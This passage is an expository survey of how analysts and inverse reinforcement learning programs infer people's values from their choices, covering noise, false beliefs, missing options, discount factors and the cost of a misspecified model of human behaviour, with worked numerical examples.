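The analyst therefore reports that Omar values the prize half as much as Nina does. If the analyst instead assumes that the prize is worth 10 to everyone, he has to conclude that Omar values the sure reward at 7. If Omar made no mistakes and took the sure reward every time, the analyst could conclude only that the prize was worth less than 6.7 to Omar, which would still be wrong.

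Choosing a fairer probability doesn't solve this. If the analyst assumes that both put their chance at 45 percent, he infers that the prize is worth 13.3 to Nina and 6.7 to Omar. Whatever single probability he uses, he will conclude that the prize is worth twice as much to Nina as to Omar, because she thinks her chance is twice as good. An economist who assumes rational expectations and uses the true probability will make the same mistake unless Nina and Omar also know that probability.

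The remedies for unequal noise don't help here, because a false belief changes the ratio as well. The prize is worth 2.5 times the sure reward to both Nina and Omar, but an analyst who assumes Omar shares Nina's belief infers a ratio of 1.25 for him. With enough choices, Swait and Louviere's test would correctly show that the two weigh the prize differently when they choose, though the analyst would be wrong to call this a difference in values.

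Different beliefs can also hide a real difference in values, as they did with Ann and Beth's bets on the flood. If Omar valued the prize at 20, he would behave exactly like Nina.

### Missing options look like rejected ones

In *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020) imagine a robot watching someone buy peanuts. The supermarket sells an expensive pack in flashy packaging and a cheap, dull one with more peanuts. The shopper notices only the flashy pack and buys it. The robot assumes she compared the two, so it infers that she likes flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

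Suppose the cheap pack is worth 2 units more than the flashy one to each of two shoppers, both with β = 1. The first always sees both packs and buys the cheap one on 88 percent of her trips. The second notices the cheap pack on only one trip in ten, so she buys it on 9 percent of her trips. An analyst who assumes the second shopper always sees both packs will infer that the flashy one is worth 2.3 units more to her than the cheap one. He would get the direction of her preference wrong whenever she noticed the cheap pack on fewer than 57 percent of trips. The arithmetic would be the same if she always looked carefully but her local shop had sold out of the cheap pack on nine trips in ten.

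Freedman and colleagues tested such errors in simulations where a person shows a robot a route across a grid with patches of lava. From the route, the robot infers how much she minds lava and how much she minds taking a long time. It has a list of the routes she could have shown, but the list is wrong. Freedman and colleagues sorted the errors by whether the best route was really open to her and by what was wrong with the list:

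| Class | Was the best route open to the person? | What is wrong with the robot's list? | Average regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Yes | It leaves out routes she had | 0.04 |
| A2 | Yes | It includes routes she didn't have | −0.04 |
| A3 | Yes | Both | −0.001 |
| B2 | No | It includes routes she didn't have | 0.228 |
| B3 | No | Both | 2.059 |

Regret is how much worse the robot did than it would have done with the right list, so a negative number means the wrong list happened to help. There is no class B1 because the list in class B includes a best route that she didn't have, so it can't merely leave routes out.

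If the person had the best route available and chose it, errors in the list did little harm on average. Freedman and colleagues proved that harmful and helpful errors cancel exactly if the person would choose the same route from either list and the two lists are as likely to be swapped as not. Even in class B3, most errors did little harm. The median regret was zero in every class, and one of the 24 runs in B3 accounts for about half of that class's total regret.

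The robot's inference moves towards the opposite of the true reward when the person's choice is the worst option on the robot's list. In one B3 example, the person had only two routes, both bad, and chose the one with slightly less lava. The robot's list left out the route she rejected and included shorter routes with less lava that she couldn't take, so it inferred that she wanted to walk a long way through lava. With a B2 list, which included the rejected route, the robot correctly inferred that she disliked lava, but still inferred that she liked long walks.

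Freedman and colleagues suggest erring towards a long list, since a list of everything the person could have done rules out B3. But this wouldn't help with the peanut shopper. She noticed only one pack, so she rejected nothing, and her choice is still the worst on a list that contains both.

### The direction of each error

Someone who underestimates her chance of success will seem to care too little about succeeding, and someone who lacks an option will seem to dislike it. The direction of an error caused by noise depends on which option is better. Noise moves choices towards an even split, so the careless group in the first example picks B 38 percent of the time, compared with 12 percent for the careful group. The careless group therefore looks bolder if B is the risky option and more cautious if B is the safe one. For the same reason, the lists of choices that economists use to measure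 risk aversion can make error-prone people look bold or cautious, depending on how the list is designed.

*Noisy Parameters in Risky Choice* (Bhatia and Loomes, 2016) shows that noise equally likely to push a person either way need not average out over many choices if her tastes also fluctuate. The paper considers a choice between $5 for certain and a 50 percent chance of $10, where x dollars are worth x^α to her. If α is below 1, each extra dollar adds less value than the last, so she is risk-averse. With α fixed at 0.9 and β at 1, she picks the gamble 43 percent of the time.

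Now suppose her α varies from one choice to the next, taking any value between 0.4 and 1.4 with equal probability. It still averages 0.9, and she is risk-averse more often than not, but she now picks the gamble slightly more than half the time.

Her bold and cautious moods don't cancel out because the two options differ more in value to her when she is bold. When α is 1.4, she values the gamble 3.0 units more than the sure $5 and takes it 95 percent of the time. When α is 0.4, she values the gamble only 0.6 units less, so decision noise often outweighs the difference and she still gambles 34 percent of the time. Bhatia and Loomes suggest that similar fluctuations might explain some of the reversals that researchers attribute to hyperbolic discounting.

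Unequal fluctuations can also reverse a comparison between two people. Bhatia and Loomes imagine a man who picks the gamble 52 percent of the time and a woman who picks it 48 percent of the time. If their tastes fluctuate equally, he is less risk-averse than she is. But if only his fluctuate, his average α is about 0.9 and hers is about 0.95, so he is more risk-averse. Bhatia and Loomes have no evidence that men's tastes fluctuate more than women's, but they point out that there was also no strong reason to expect a difference in risk aversion before anyone had compared men's and women's choices.

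## Assumptions and data that make the separation possible

To compare people's values, an analyst has to supplement the record of their choices with an assumption, such as that people know the odds, or with a different kind of data, such as a record of what they do when circumstances change.

### Assuming that people know the odds

Under rational expectations, an analyst with enough data can estimate the actual probabilities and use them as people's beliefs, so beliefs are no longer unknown. Economists also often fix the discount factor γ in advance. Rawat and Rust cite a 2020 result by Abbring and Daljord that the data can determine γ if the analyst assumes rational expectations and restricts the rewards in certain ways.

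These assumptions don't identify the rewards, because potential shaping still leaves one free number for each situation.

If people are wrong about the odds, the error distorts the estimates of their rewards, as it did when Omar seemed to value the prize half as much as Nina. But a mistake that everyone shares distorts comparisons between people less. If Nina and Omar both believed their chance was 30 percent when it was 60 percent, the analyst would underestimate the value of the prize by half for each of them, but would still correctly report that they value it equally.

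### Fixing the reward of one action

An *anchor action* is one whose reward the analyst already knows. If each situation has one, the analyst can work out the anchor's total value Q from its reward and how often the person chooses it. The analyst can then use the observed odds to find Q for every other action, and subtract the future value to get the immediate reward.

Valuing resting at 0 can be the wrong anchor for the runner, even though it seems safe to assume that doing nothing is worth nothing. If she dislikes running and enjoys being fit, resting on a fit day is worth 10 to her. An analyst who values resting at 0 every day will conclude that running is worth 6 and fitness nothing. His model will fit her behaviour perfectly until the fitness pill arrives. Rawat and Rust warn that any wrong anchor can mislead in this way.

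Some anchors are easier to defend. Rawat and Rust describe a 2026 study by Lee and colleagues of people who read fiction in paid episodes. Readers can stop at any point, and the researchers set the reward for stopping and for everything afterward to zero. This lets them separate how much a reader enjoys an episode from how much she looks forward to the next. The estimates are then relative to whatever readers do instead. If one reader has a shelf of unread novels and another has nothing else to read, the first will seem to like the story less, though they may differ only in their alternatives.

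### Watching the same person in a changed world

Cao and colleagues proved that two records of a runner's actions can separate a run's immediate value to her from its later value. This works if her rewards are the same in both records but the effects of her actions, or her discount factor, differ enough between them. At most one reward function then fits both records, apart from a constant added to every reward.

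Suppose the pill arrives, and she cuts her runs from 95 percent of mornings to 18 percent. Running no longer affects her fitness, so these choices show what a run is worth by itself. With β = 0.5, it is worth

log(0.18 / 0.82) / 0.5 ≈ −3

Before the pill, the same calculation gives log(0.95 / 0.05) / 0.5 ≈ 6, which is the value of the run plus tomorrow's fitness discounted by 0.9. A fit day must therefore be worth 10:

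−3 + 0.9 × 10 = 6

Even if the observer doesn't know β, he learns that she values a fit day about three times as much as she dislikes a run.

The explanation that she loves running fails because it does not work in both worlds. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) expresses the condition in terms of potential shaping. The reward stays ambiguous if some pair of potential functions, one for each environment, shapes it into the same new reward in both. The shaping that turned a reluctant runner into an enthusiast relied on the fact that only a run led to a fit day, and that is no longer true after the pill.

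Small changes are much less informative. Suppose the change is a mild illness instead of the pill, so that a run now makes her fit only 98 percent of the time. She will run on 94.8 percent of mornings if she dislikes running and 95.3 percent if she loves it. The theorem still applies, but an observer would need about 10,000 mornings, or 27 years, to tell these rates apart with any confidence. Cao and colleagues note that this sensitivity to estimation error matters a great deal in practice.

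The method also assumes that she knows what has changed. If she doesn't believe that the pill works, she will still run on 95 percent of mornings, and the observer will conclude that she loves running, with no evidence in either record that he is wrong.

Cao and colleagues' condition for whether two environments differ enough is hard to check. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replaced it with one that a computer can check. With n situations, there are 2n unknowns, which are the total value of each situation in each environment. The reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when the two environments provide 2n − 1 independent equations. In 100 randomly generated pairs of environments with 18 situations and five actions, they always found the required 35 independent equations. The condition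 also held on a grid of 100 squares where the agent slipped to a random neighbouring square on 40 percent of moves in one version and 20 percent in the other.

Rolland and colleagues also proved that an observer can't identify some rewards, no matter how many environments they see. If the weather changes in the same way whatever the runner does, the observer can't tell from her choices how much she likes sunshine for its own sake, and could miss a real difference in how much two runners like it.

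An analyst who can't fully identify people's values may still be able to predict what they will do. In a grid with wind that the agents couldn't control, Rolland and colleagues never identified the full reward. But after they had observed four agents in different winds, observing more agents added nothing, and the recovered reward led to the right behaviour under a new pattern of wind. In a model of a firm's investment decisions, they removed the ambiguity completely by assuming that the firm cared only about a weighted sum of its output, its capital and its spending on investment. An analyst who leaves something important out of such a sum may attribute its effects to the items that are included.

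### Learning from people who share a goal

The two records can also come from two people with the same rewards, such as the runner and her twin, whose γ is 0.5 and who runs on 73 percent of mornings. Running and tomorrow's fitness together are worth 6 to the runner and 2 to the twin. If c is the reward of a run and f that of a fit day, then

c + 0.9f = 6 and c + 0.5f = 2

which gives f = 10 and c = −3. But if the analyst wrongly believes that the twin's γ is 0.8, he gets f = 40 and c = −30. These figures also fit both sisters perfectly.

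Yao, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons*, studied how to infer a reward from agents' behaviour when the agents' discount factors are unknown. They showed that if the assumed discount factors are wrong, either no reward fits the behaviour or the only one that fits may be false. In a small test problem with two agents, every pair of discount factors they tried produced a reward that explained the behaviour, but about 40 percent of these rewards led to large errors in new tasks. With three agents, only the true discount factors produced a reward that fit, in all three of their test problems, when they searched in steps of 0.01. They did not prove that three agents are always enough to identify the discount factors.

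Yao and colleagues leave to future work the case in which people differ in both their rewards and their planning horizons. Rolland and colleagues propose watching one person whose environment changes over time. A better way to compare groups would be to do this for each group separately and then compare the results, without first assuming that the groups want the same things.

### Starting from a known goal

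Sometimes the goal is obvious, so the analyst can use it to infer beliefs. A professional tennis player wants to win his service game, the run of points in which he serves. Anderson, Rosen and colleagues (2024) used this goal in *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis* to ask whether the best players serve as well as they could.

A server can aim at the receiver's left, right or body. If one direction gave him a better chance of winning, he should use it more, and the receiver would come to expect it. In equilibrium, the server's chance of winning the game should therefore be the same whichever direction he picks. Anderson and colleagues rejected this prediction for most of the elite players they analysed, including Roger Federer, Rafael Nadal and Novak Djokovic. They estimated that by choosing directions better, Nadal could raise his chance of winning a service game against Djokovic from 71 percent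 to 91.5 percent, as long as Djokovic didn't adapt. A small gain per point produces a larger gain per game, so a server who wins 55 percent of points instead of 50 percent wins 62.3 percent of his service games instead of 50 percent.

An analyst who assumed rational expectations and didn't know the goal would have to conclude that Nadal likes serving in some directions for its own sake. Anderson and colleagues instead compared models in which servers think ahead to the end of the serve, the point or the whole game. The end-of-the-point model usually fitted best. In that model, the players chose almost perfectly given their beliefs about their chances with each kind of serve, but those beliefs were wrong. Anderson and colleagues therefore attribute the lost games mainly to false beliefs, not to an inability to choose well.

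This conclusion depends on the assumed goal. If a player avoids some serves to protect a sore shoulder, the method will mistake his caution for a false belief about where he wins points. The conclusion also depends on the finding that players serve badly, which other economists dispute. In *Expertise, Gender, and Equilibrium Play*, Gauriot, Page and Wooders (2023) examined nearly half a million serves and found that men's win rates fit the equilibrium theory very closely, and women's somewhat less so. Anderson and colleagues attribute the conflicting results mainly to their more sensitive test, which follows whole service games instead of treating each point separately.

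Knowing the goal also helps us study skill. A serve aimed near the line is harder to return but more likely to go out, so a player whose serves scatter widely should aim further inside. He may look timid when he is only allowing for his inaccuracy. We can't tell which from match records because they don't show where he was aiming.

For *Stated, Realized, and Optimal Aiming Strategies for the Tennis Serve* (2026), Sandholtz, Hanson and colleagues asked eight college players to mark their ideal targets with tape, then recorded 567 serves at them. They used the scatter of each player's serves to calculate where he should have aimed. The marked target was closer to the lines than the centre of the serves was in 57 of 64 cases, one for each combination of player, target area and first or second serve. The centres were somewhat too close to the lines in 44 cases, but they were much nearer the best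 target than the marks were. An analyst who relied on the marks would have thought the players bolder than they were on court. Some players were present while others chose their targets, which may have influenced the marks.

Researchers can use known goals in other settings, by training programs on tasks with known rewards or by judging doctors' skill from their patients' outcomes.

### Declaring how badly people choose

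Most of these methods need a formula for how people make mistakes. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) requires only that someone declare a limit on how far each person's behaviour could fall short of the best possible score. For each person, or *demonstrator*, the program finds every reward function under which the behaviour stays within that limit. It then keeps only the reward functions that are compatible with all the demonstrators, which make up the *feasible set*.

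Suppose Anna chooses each day between the motorway and the coast road, and takes the motorway on 90 percent of days. To fix the scale, assume that the rewards of the two roads can't be negative and add up to 1. Assume also that she loses at most 0.09 per day on average compared with always taking the better road. If the motorway is better by some amount d, she loses 0.1d per day on average, so d can be at most 0.9. If the coast road is better by d, she loses 0.9d, so d can be at most 0.1.

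Ben takes the motorway on 60 percent of days and has a declared limit of 0.3. By the same reasoning, the motorway is better by at most 0.75 or the coast road by at most 0.5. When we combine both drivers' bounds, the motorway could be up to 0.75 better or the coast road up to 0.1 better, so we still can't tell which road is better.

It doesn't matter whether Anna and Ben sometimes take the worse road at random or because they make the same mistake every Monday. Kim and colleagues proved that adding demonstrators never enlarges the feasible set. They also proved that the set can come close to the rewards that would make the best behaviour optimal, even if no demonstrator is nearly perfect, provided that their various failures rule out enough of the alternatives. They constructed cases in which two standard methods, one based on Boltzmann-style choice and one on ranking the demonstrators, remain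 wrong by a fixed amount while the error of their own method can be made as small as one likes. But a reward that is the same for every action always stays in the set, because it makes no action worse than another, so a program that has to pick a single reward needs a further rule.

The method assumes that the declared limits are correct. If the motorway is really better by 0.8, Ben loses 0.32 a day, which exceeds his declared limit of 0.3. The method then rules out the true value but keeps false ones such as 0.7. Whoever sets the limits must therefore already know roughly how well each person pursues the goal that the program is meant to infer. The method also assumes that Anna and Ben share that goal, so it can't show whether they do.

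### Assuming that everyone wants the same things

In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (1977), George Stigler and Gary Becker argued that economists should assume that nearly everyone has similar tastes and that these tastes are stable over time, and should explain differences in behaviour by prices, incomes and skills.

Suppose one woman goes to a concert every week and her neighbour never goes. Stigler and Becker would attribute this to a difference in skill, though it looks like a difference in taste. In their account, both women want the enjoyment that music can give, which people produce for themselves from time, money and skill. The concertgoer has listened for years, so an hour of music gives her more enjoyment than it would give her neighbour, and so she listens more. This also explains why people listen more as they learn more about music, without supposing that their tastes change.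 Stigler and Becker explained old people's loyalty to their habits in a similar way, because learning about alternatives takes effort and an old person has fewer years left in which to benefit.

Their main argument was that anyone can explain any behaviour by saying that tastes differ. Economists had no useful theory of where tastes come from, so such explanations predicted nothing and ended the inquiry. A researcher who explains behaviour by prices or skills knows what to look for next. If the neighbour stays away because tickets are expensive, cheaper tickets should bring her in, and if she lacks the training to enjoy the music, lessons should help.

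A researcher who assumes that people have the same tastes can't discover that their tastes differ. If the neighbour still stays home when tickets and lessons are cheap, the researcher can attribute this to some other constraint or lack of skill that he hasn't measured. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem guarantees that some planner will reconcile her behaviour with a love of music. An unmeasured lack of skill at enjoying concerts is as easy to invent as an unmeasured dislike of them.

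Stigler and Becker accepted that nobody could prove their thesis directly. They would probably reply that it is a rule for doing research, that economists should judge it by the predictions it leads to, and that people who appeal to tastes usually stop looking for other explanations too early. This is a good reason to look for differences in prices and skills first, but not to assume that such differences explain whatever remains unexplained.

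Their approach also has the same weakness as Duncker's argument about moral disagreement, because almost everyone agrees if their values are described broadly enough. The concertgoer and her neighbour may both want enjoyment, but they have different values in the sense used here if one loves music for its own sake and the other would prefer gardening no matter how well she understood music.

### Recovering values and information together

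In *Identifying Behavioral Types*, Kops, Manzini and colleagues (2026) consider an analyst who sees only how many people choose each option. The people belong to several types, which may differ in their tastes or in which options they notice. The analyst knows which options each type never picks, but not how often it picks the others. Kops and colleagues proved that he can almost always work out how common each type is if he can match every type to an option it might choose without using any option twice. If no such matching exists, he can't.

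Suppose a canteen serves steak, lentils and salad. Some customers are vegans, some want only steak, and some never look past the first dish on the counter, which is steak. The steak-lovers and the inattentive customers both choose steak, so we can't tell from sales figures how many there are of each. Kops and colleagues show that observing choices on several occasions makes these numbers easier to identify. If the canteen puts the lentils first one day, the inattentive customers will switch to lentils while the steak-lovers keep choosing steak.

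Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Scrutiny and Conservatism*, use a different kind of data: which options people want to have available, as well as which ones they later choose. In their example, a doctor decides which treatments to consider before a test tells her more about her patient. Patients are equally likely to be of two types, and the treatments have these values:

| Treatment | Type 1 patient | Type 2 patient |
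|---|---|---|
| Established | 10 | 1 |
| Standard | 5 | 6 |
| Experimental | 14 | −2.5 |

The doctor expects someone to ask afterwards why she didn't use the treatment that turned out to be best, so she subtracts from each result K times the gap between it and the best result available on her list. If her test identifies the type correctly 60 percent of the time, adding the experimental treatment raises the average result from 6 to 6.5 but also raises the average gap from 2 to 3.5, so she will leave it off the list if K is more than 1/3. If the test is right 80 percent of the time, she will leave it off only if K is more than 5/3.

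If she leaves it off, an observer can't tell whether she has a poor test and a mild dislike of being second-guessed or a good test and a strong dislike. Cheung and Wang proved that even with a complete record of which lists she prefers, an observer can find only a minimum for the quality of her information and for K, the strength of her dislike. Any other explanation of her preferences requires better information and at least as large a K.

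Her later choices of treatment show how good her information is. Once the list is fixed, the best result possible in hindsight is the same whatever she picks, so K doesn't affect her choice, which depends on what the test tells her. Suppose the list includes a treatment that is worth using only when the patient is at least 70 percent likely to be type 1. A doctor with the 60 percent test will never use it, and one with the 80 percent test will use it for half her patients. Once the observer knows how good her information is, he or she can work out K from the lists the doctor preferred.

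This assumes that she always makes the best use of her test results. If she misreads them, the observer may mistake her lack of skill for a lack of information and get K wrong as well. Even a correct K may reflect her own regret, which would count here as a value, or the threat of a lawsuit, which would count as a constraint. Cheung and Wang leave open which it is.

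## How much a wrong model of the person costs

Most ways of inferring values need a description of how people choose, and no description is perfect. If a small error in the description caused only a small error in the inferred values, analysts could accept it and improve the description over time. Existing theorems seem to support both optimism and pessimism about whether the resulting error stays small.

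In 2017, the machine-learning researchers Steinhardt and Evans warned that a program can be wrong about what a person can do, what they know, and what they are planning. For example, if it wrongly assumes that a man knew a café had closed, it will conclude from his trip there that he wanted a walk.

They were especially worried that good predictions might hide such errors. Suppose a student does boring work for 99 days to reach an important goal on day 100. A program that models him as enjoying boring work will predict his behaviour correctly on 99 of those days. A program that has his goal right, but is slightly wrong about how the work leads to it, may well predict his behaviour less accurately.

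Steinhardt and Evans also simulated Alice, who has nine days to complete a tedious task and leaves it until the last day. Finishing early is slightly better, so someone who made no mistakes would start on the first day or never. One program assumed that Alice was rational apart from random noise. After six days of delay, it assigned a very high probability to her not caring about the task. When she did the work, the program attributed all her behavior to noise, and its estimate of how much she cared returned to roughly its starting value. A second program allowed for hyperbolic discounting and never assigned a high probability to her not caring.

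An analyst who compared Alice with a prompt colleague on day six could therefore mistake procrastination for a difference in values. Most large datasets make this mistake easier because they record many people briefly, and two people who act differently during a brief record may be at different stages of the same plan.

### When a small error stays small

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, studied programs that describe a reward function by one or more unknown numbers, θ, and pick the θ that makes the observed actions most probable. They measured the error in the inferred reward by the squared distance between the inferred θ and the true one. They measured the error in the model of the person by the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

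KL = Σ p(a) log(p(a) / q(a))

where p(a) is the probability that the person takes action a and q(a) is the probability that the model gives it. The divergence is zero if the two sets of probabilities match, and grows as the model gets worse at predicting her.

Their Theorem 2 applies when people choose from a continuous range, such as how hard to press a pedal. For any model and any set of observed actions, there could be a person whose behaviour is arbitrarily close to the model's in every situation and for every possible reward, but whose inferred reward is badly wrong. The theorem puts the squared error above half the largest squared distance between any two candidate rewards. That constant is too high, because if the inferred θ is in the middle of its range, the true θ can be at most half the range away, which makes the squared error at most a quarter of the squared range. An error of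 half the range is still very large.

In the paper's example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1, and a parameter θ represents her preference. She likes low numbers if θ is near 0 and high numbers if it is near 1. The program sees her pick 1 and infers that she likes high numbers. She actually likes low numbers, but she is a billion times more likely than the model predicts to pick from a sliver at the top of the range. If that sliver is a trillionth of the range wide, she picks from it less than once in a thousand times. The model therefore describes her behavior almost perfectly, but the program's inference is wrong because the only choice it saw came from the sliver.

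Hong and colleagues call this construction adversarial because the person's quirk affects exactly the actions the observer happened to see. Real biases don't depend on which actions end up in a dataset. The theorem requires the observed actions to be her most likely ones, but this is a weak requirement when she chooses from a continuous range. Each number in the sliver is at least as likely as any other, yet the sliver is so narrow that she nearly always picks a number outside it.

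They exclude such cases with a condition called *strong log-concavity*. The logarithm of each action's probability, plotted against θ, must bend downwards everywhere by at least some amount c, so it can have only one peak. So if raising the reward for reaching a goal has made an action less likely, raising it further can't make the action more likely again. Sensible behaviour can violate this condition. Hong and colleagues describe a small grid in which going up is the best move if θ is below 4 or above 6, but not in between.

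If the condition holds for both the person and the model, Theorem 3 limits the average error in the inferred reward:

E[(distance between inferred and true θ)²] ≤ (2/c) × E[KL]

The average on the right covers only situations the person actually gets into, and only her true reward, so it is a less strict measure of the model's error than the one in Theorem 2.

Suppose option A is worth 1 unit more than option B to a woman whose β is 1.2, and an analyst assumes that β is 1. She picks A 77 percent of the time. His model would predict 73 percent if he knew the true gain, so the divergence is about 0.0037. He infers a gain of 1.2, so his squared error is 0.04. If he considers only gains between −2 and 2, c is about 0.105 and the theorem allows a squared error of up to 0.07. If he considers gains between −5 and 5, c falls to about 0.004 and the limit rises to about 2, which would allow an error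 larger than the true gain. The limit is weaker for the wider range because almost always picking the same option is weak evidence of how strongly someone prefers it.

Hong and colleagues also derived limits on the divergence for two biases, short-sightedness and false beliefs about what actions do. Both limits shrink in proportion to the bias, but they can be very loose. In their experimental grids, mistaking a discount factor of 0.98 for 0.97 gives a limit of about 670, whereas a model that guessed at random among the five available moves would have a divergence of at most 1.6.

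The experiments were more encouraging than these limits. In three simulated grids, an agent could head for a distant goal worth 3 or stop at a nearer waypoint worth 1. Lava blocked some of the routes, and 30 percent of moves went in the wrong direction. Some agents underestimated the risk of slipping and so headed for the distant goal too often. Others gave too little weight to future rewards and stopped at the waypoint too often. The program treated all of them as Boltzmann-rational when it estimated what the goal was worth. Its error grew less than proportionally with the divergence, and small divergences led to small errors.

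Hong and colleagues found the same pattern in Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The program had to infer where the player was trying to land. Some simulated players misjudged their engines and others were still learning. The researchers also recorded ten people playing and trained a model to imitate them. These players tended to allow too little for gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. As the researchers changed the assumed model in steps from a near-perfect player to this imitation, the program's inferences about the landing place became steadily more accurate.

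However, each of these tests had only one unknown number. A program that is given everything about the reward except the value of the goal can overestimate or underestimate that value, but it can't infer that the agent wants to walk through lava.

### When a small error becomes a large one

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, reached a much more pessimistic conclusion, partly because they measured errors in the reward differently. If one tourist prefers the coast to the mountains by 0.01 units and another prefers the mountains by 0.01, their rewards are close together in ordinary distance, but they rank every pair of holidays in opposite orders. Conversely, multiplying all of someone's rewards by 1,000 changes them greatly by that measure without changing how she ranks anything.

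Skalse and Abate therefore used a distance called STARC, which they had developed with colleagues. Calculating it takes three steps:

1. For each of the two reward functions, find all the versions that differ only by potential shaping or by moving reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing its average. Keep the smallest version.
2. Rescale both of these to length 1, unless one is zero.
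3. Take half the distance between them.

The result is 0 if the two reward functions rank all policies in the same order, 1 if they rank them in opposite orders, and about 0.71 if they are almost unrelated. If only one of them treats all policies as equally good, the result is 0.5. The result is small exactly when a person with one reward function would lose little from a helper who pursued the other.

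With this measure, Skalse and Abate found a necessary and sufficient condition for a wrong model to be safe. An analyst who assumes Boltzmann rationality can be sure of an error of at most ε if and only if people with any given reward behave as Boltzmann-rational people would with some reward at most ε away from it. For example, a woman who always slightly overrates the pleasure of being fit behaves like someone who enjoys it slightly more, so the analyst's error will be small. The condition is hard to check because that requires knowing how people's values produce their behaviour. Skalse and Abate themselves call it "rather opaque", and go on to study particular kinds of error.

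Skalse and Abate begin with models that are very slightly wrong about how often people choose each action. With β = 1, the tourist who prefers the coast chooses it 50.25 percent of the time, and the one who prefers the mountains chooses the coast 49.75 percent of the time. An error of half a percentage point is enough for an analyst to mistake one for the other, though their preferences are opposite. Skalse and Abate proved that this can happen with any model in which behaviour changes smoothly with the reward. Ignoring small rewards doesn't help, because potential shaping can add large amounts to the reward without affecting any choice. An analyst could avoid the problem by ruling out people who are almost indifferent between all their plans, but would need to know that a person isn't one of them before looking at that person's behaviour.

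They also proved that, in every environment where actions affect what happens next, any error in the assumed discount factor can make the inferred reward wrong by as much as 0.5.

The woman who goes running shows why. Her γ is 0.9, and running and the fitness it brings the next day are together worth 6 to her. An analyst who thinks her γ is 0.89 will accept any reward c for a run and f for a fit day that satisfy

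c + 0.89f = 6

One solution is c = −3 and f = 10.1, which is very close to the true values. Another is c = 896 and f = −1,000, which would mean she loves running and hates being fit. With her real discount factor, those rewards would make a run worth 896 − 900 = −4, so a coach who relied on them would advise her not to run. The error in γ is only 0.01, but potential shaping lets the analyst multiply it by an arbitrarily large number.

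A wrong belief about what actions do causes similar trouble. Skalse and Abate imagine a slippery grid where an agent that tries to go right is equally likely to move directly right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right. Suppose one agent gets a reward of 1 for each of these outcomes, while another gets −1 for moving directly right and 2 for each diagonal. Trying to go right is worth 1 on average to both. If the rewards for moving left are the same with the signs reversed, and moving straight up or down is worth nothing, the two agents will behave identically on the slippery grid. On a dry grid, where every move goes as intended, the first would go right and the second would go left.

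A program that wrongly assumes the grid is dry will infer the same reward for both agents. The agents' rewards on a dry grid are opposites, at a distance of 1, so the inferred reward must be at least 0.5 away from one of them.

By contrast, a wrong β does no harm by this measure, because it changes only the overall size of the inferred rewards, which STARC ignores. Skalse and Abate had proved this for the Boltzmann model a year earlier, in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Ignoring size is fine for working out which plans someone would prefer, but not for judging whether patients care about a treatment as much as their carers do.

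### Why the two conclusions differ

The results are compatible because they use different measures of error. The two tourists are 0.02 apart in ordinary distance, so confusing them is a tiny error by Hong and colleagues' measure, but it is the largest error possible by Skalse and Abate's. The second measure matters to a travel agent if the tourists will go wherever he sends them, but they won't lose much either way, since neither has a strong preference.

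Skalse and Abate also ask for a guarantee that covers every possible reward function, so a single bad case breaks it. Theorem 3 instead averages over the datasets that one person with one reward would produce. The solution in which the runner adores running and hates fitness breaks Skalse and Abate's guarantee, however implausible that solution is. With an error of 0.01 in γ, the inferred rewards make staying in bed the best choice only if f is below −600, and an analyst could reasonably dismiss such numbers. Skalse and Abate accept that a guarantee for a limited set of reward functions is enough if the true reward probably belongs to that set and the program considers only that set.

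The most important difference is that Hong and colleagues assumed that the data pick out a unique reward. They treated ambiguity as a separate problem, but their theorem depends on its absence. Raising the runner's f by 1 and lowering her c by 0.9 changes none of her choices. The probability of her behaviour is therefore flat in that direction, so the theorem's c (the curvature, not the reward for a run) is zero and the limit 2/c is infinite. Theorem 3 gives no protection until the analyst resolves the ambiguity, perhaps by fixing the reward for a run at −3. A small error in γ then does little damage, provided that −3 is right.

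Recent work on more limited problems has found that errors usually shrink as models improve. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) consider an observer who can choose the environment where they watch an expert. The reward is a weighted sum of known features, with bounded weights. They measure error by how much the expert would lose by following the best policy for the inferred reward. If the observer's model of the expert is wrong, the extra error is proportional to how far the expert falls short of the behaviour the model predicts. However, their example of a wrong model is a wrong β, an error that Skalse and Abate found harmless.

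*Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) covers programs that learn from people's comparisons when part of the situation is hidden. In this setting, the bias from wrong estimates of the hidden part shrinks roughly with the square root of the estimation error, so halving the bias requires cutting that error to about a quarter.

The assumed model also matters for people who are still learning. Their behaviour may reveal only their favourite actions, but *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* proves that a program can infer how much a learner values each action if her choices follow the Boltzmann formula and her estimates of the rewards improve fast enough.

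### When mistakes reveal more than good choices

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found that irrationality can help an observer find out what people want, as long as the observer knows what kind of irrationality it is. They tested this on simulated people, because nobody knows a real person's reward function well enough to check the answer. The simulations covered eight kinds of bias, including optimism, short-sightedness and an exaggerated sense of control.

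One of their examples is a small frozen lake with holes in the ice and two prizes. The larger prize is worth 4, and the smaller one is worth either 1 or nothing. Someone who plans well always takes the long way round a hole to the larger prize, so an observer can't learn from her route what the smaller one is worth to her. Someone who looks only five steps ahead goes for the smaller prize if it is worth 1 and for the larger one if it is worth nothing, so an observer who knows she is short-sighted can tell its worth to her from her route.

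In 20 randomly generated environments, seven of the eight biases made behaviour more informative than perfect rationality when the bias had the right strength and the program knew about it. In a driving simulation, the program had to work out which of four reward functions a driver had. When the driver planned seven steps ahead, she merged between two cars whatever her reward function was, so the program learned almost nothing. When she planned only three steps ahead, she left the road to overtake if she cared enough about speed. The probability the program gave to the correct reward function then typically rose from 25 percent to about 50 percent.

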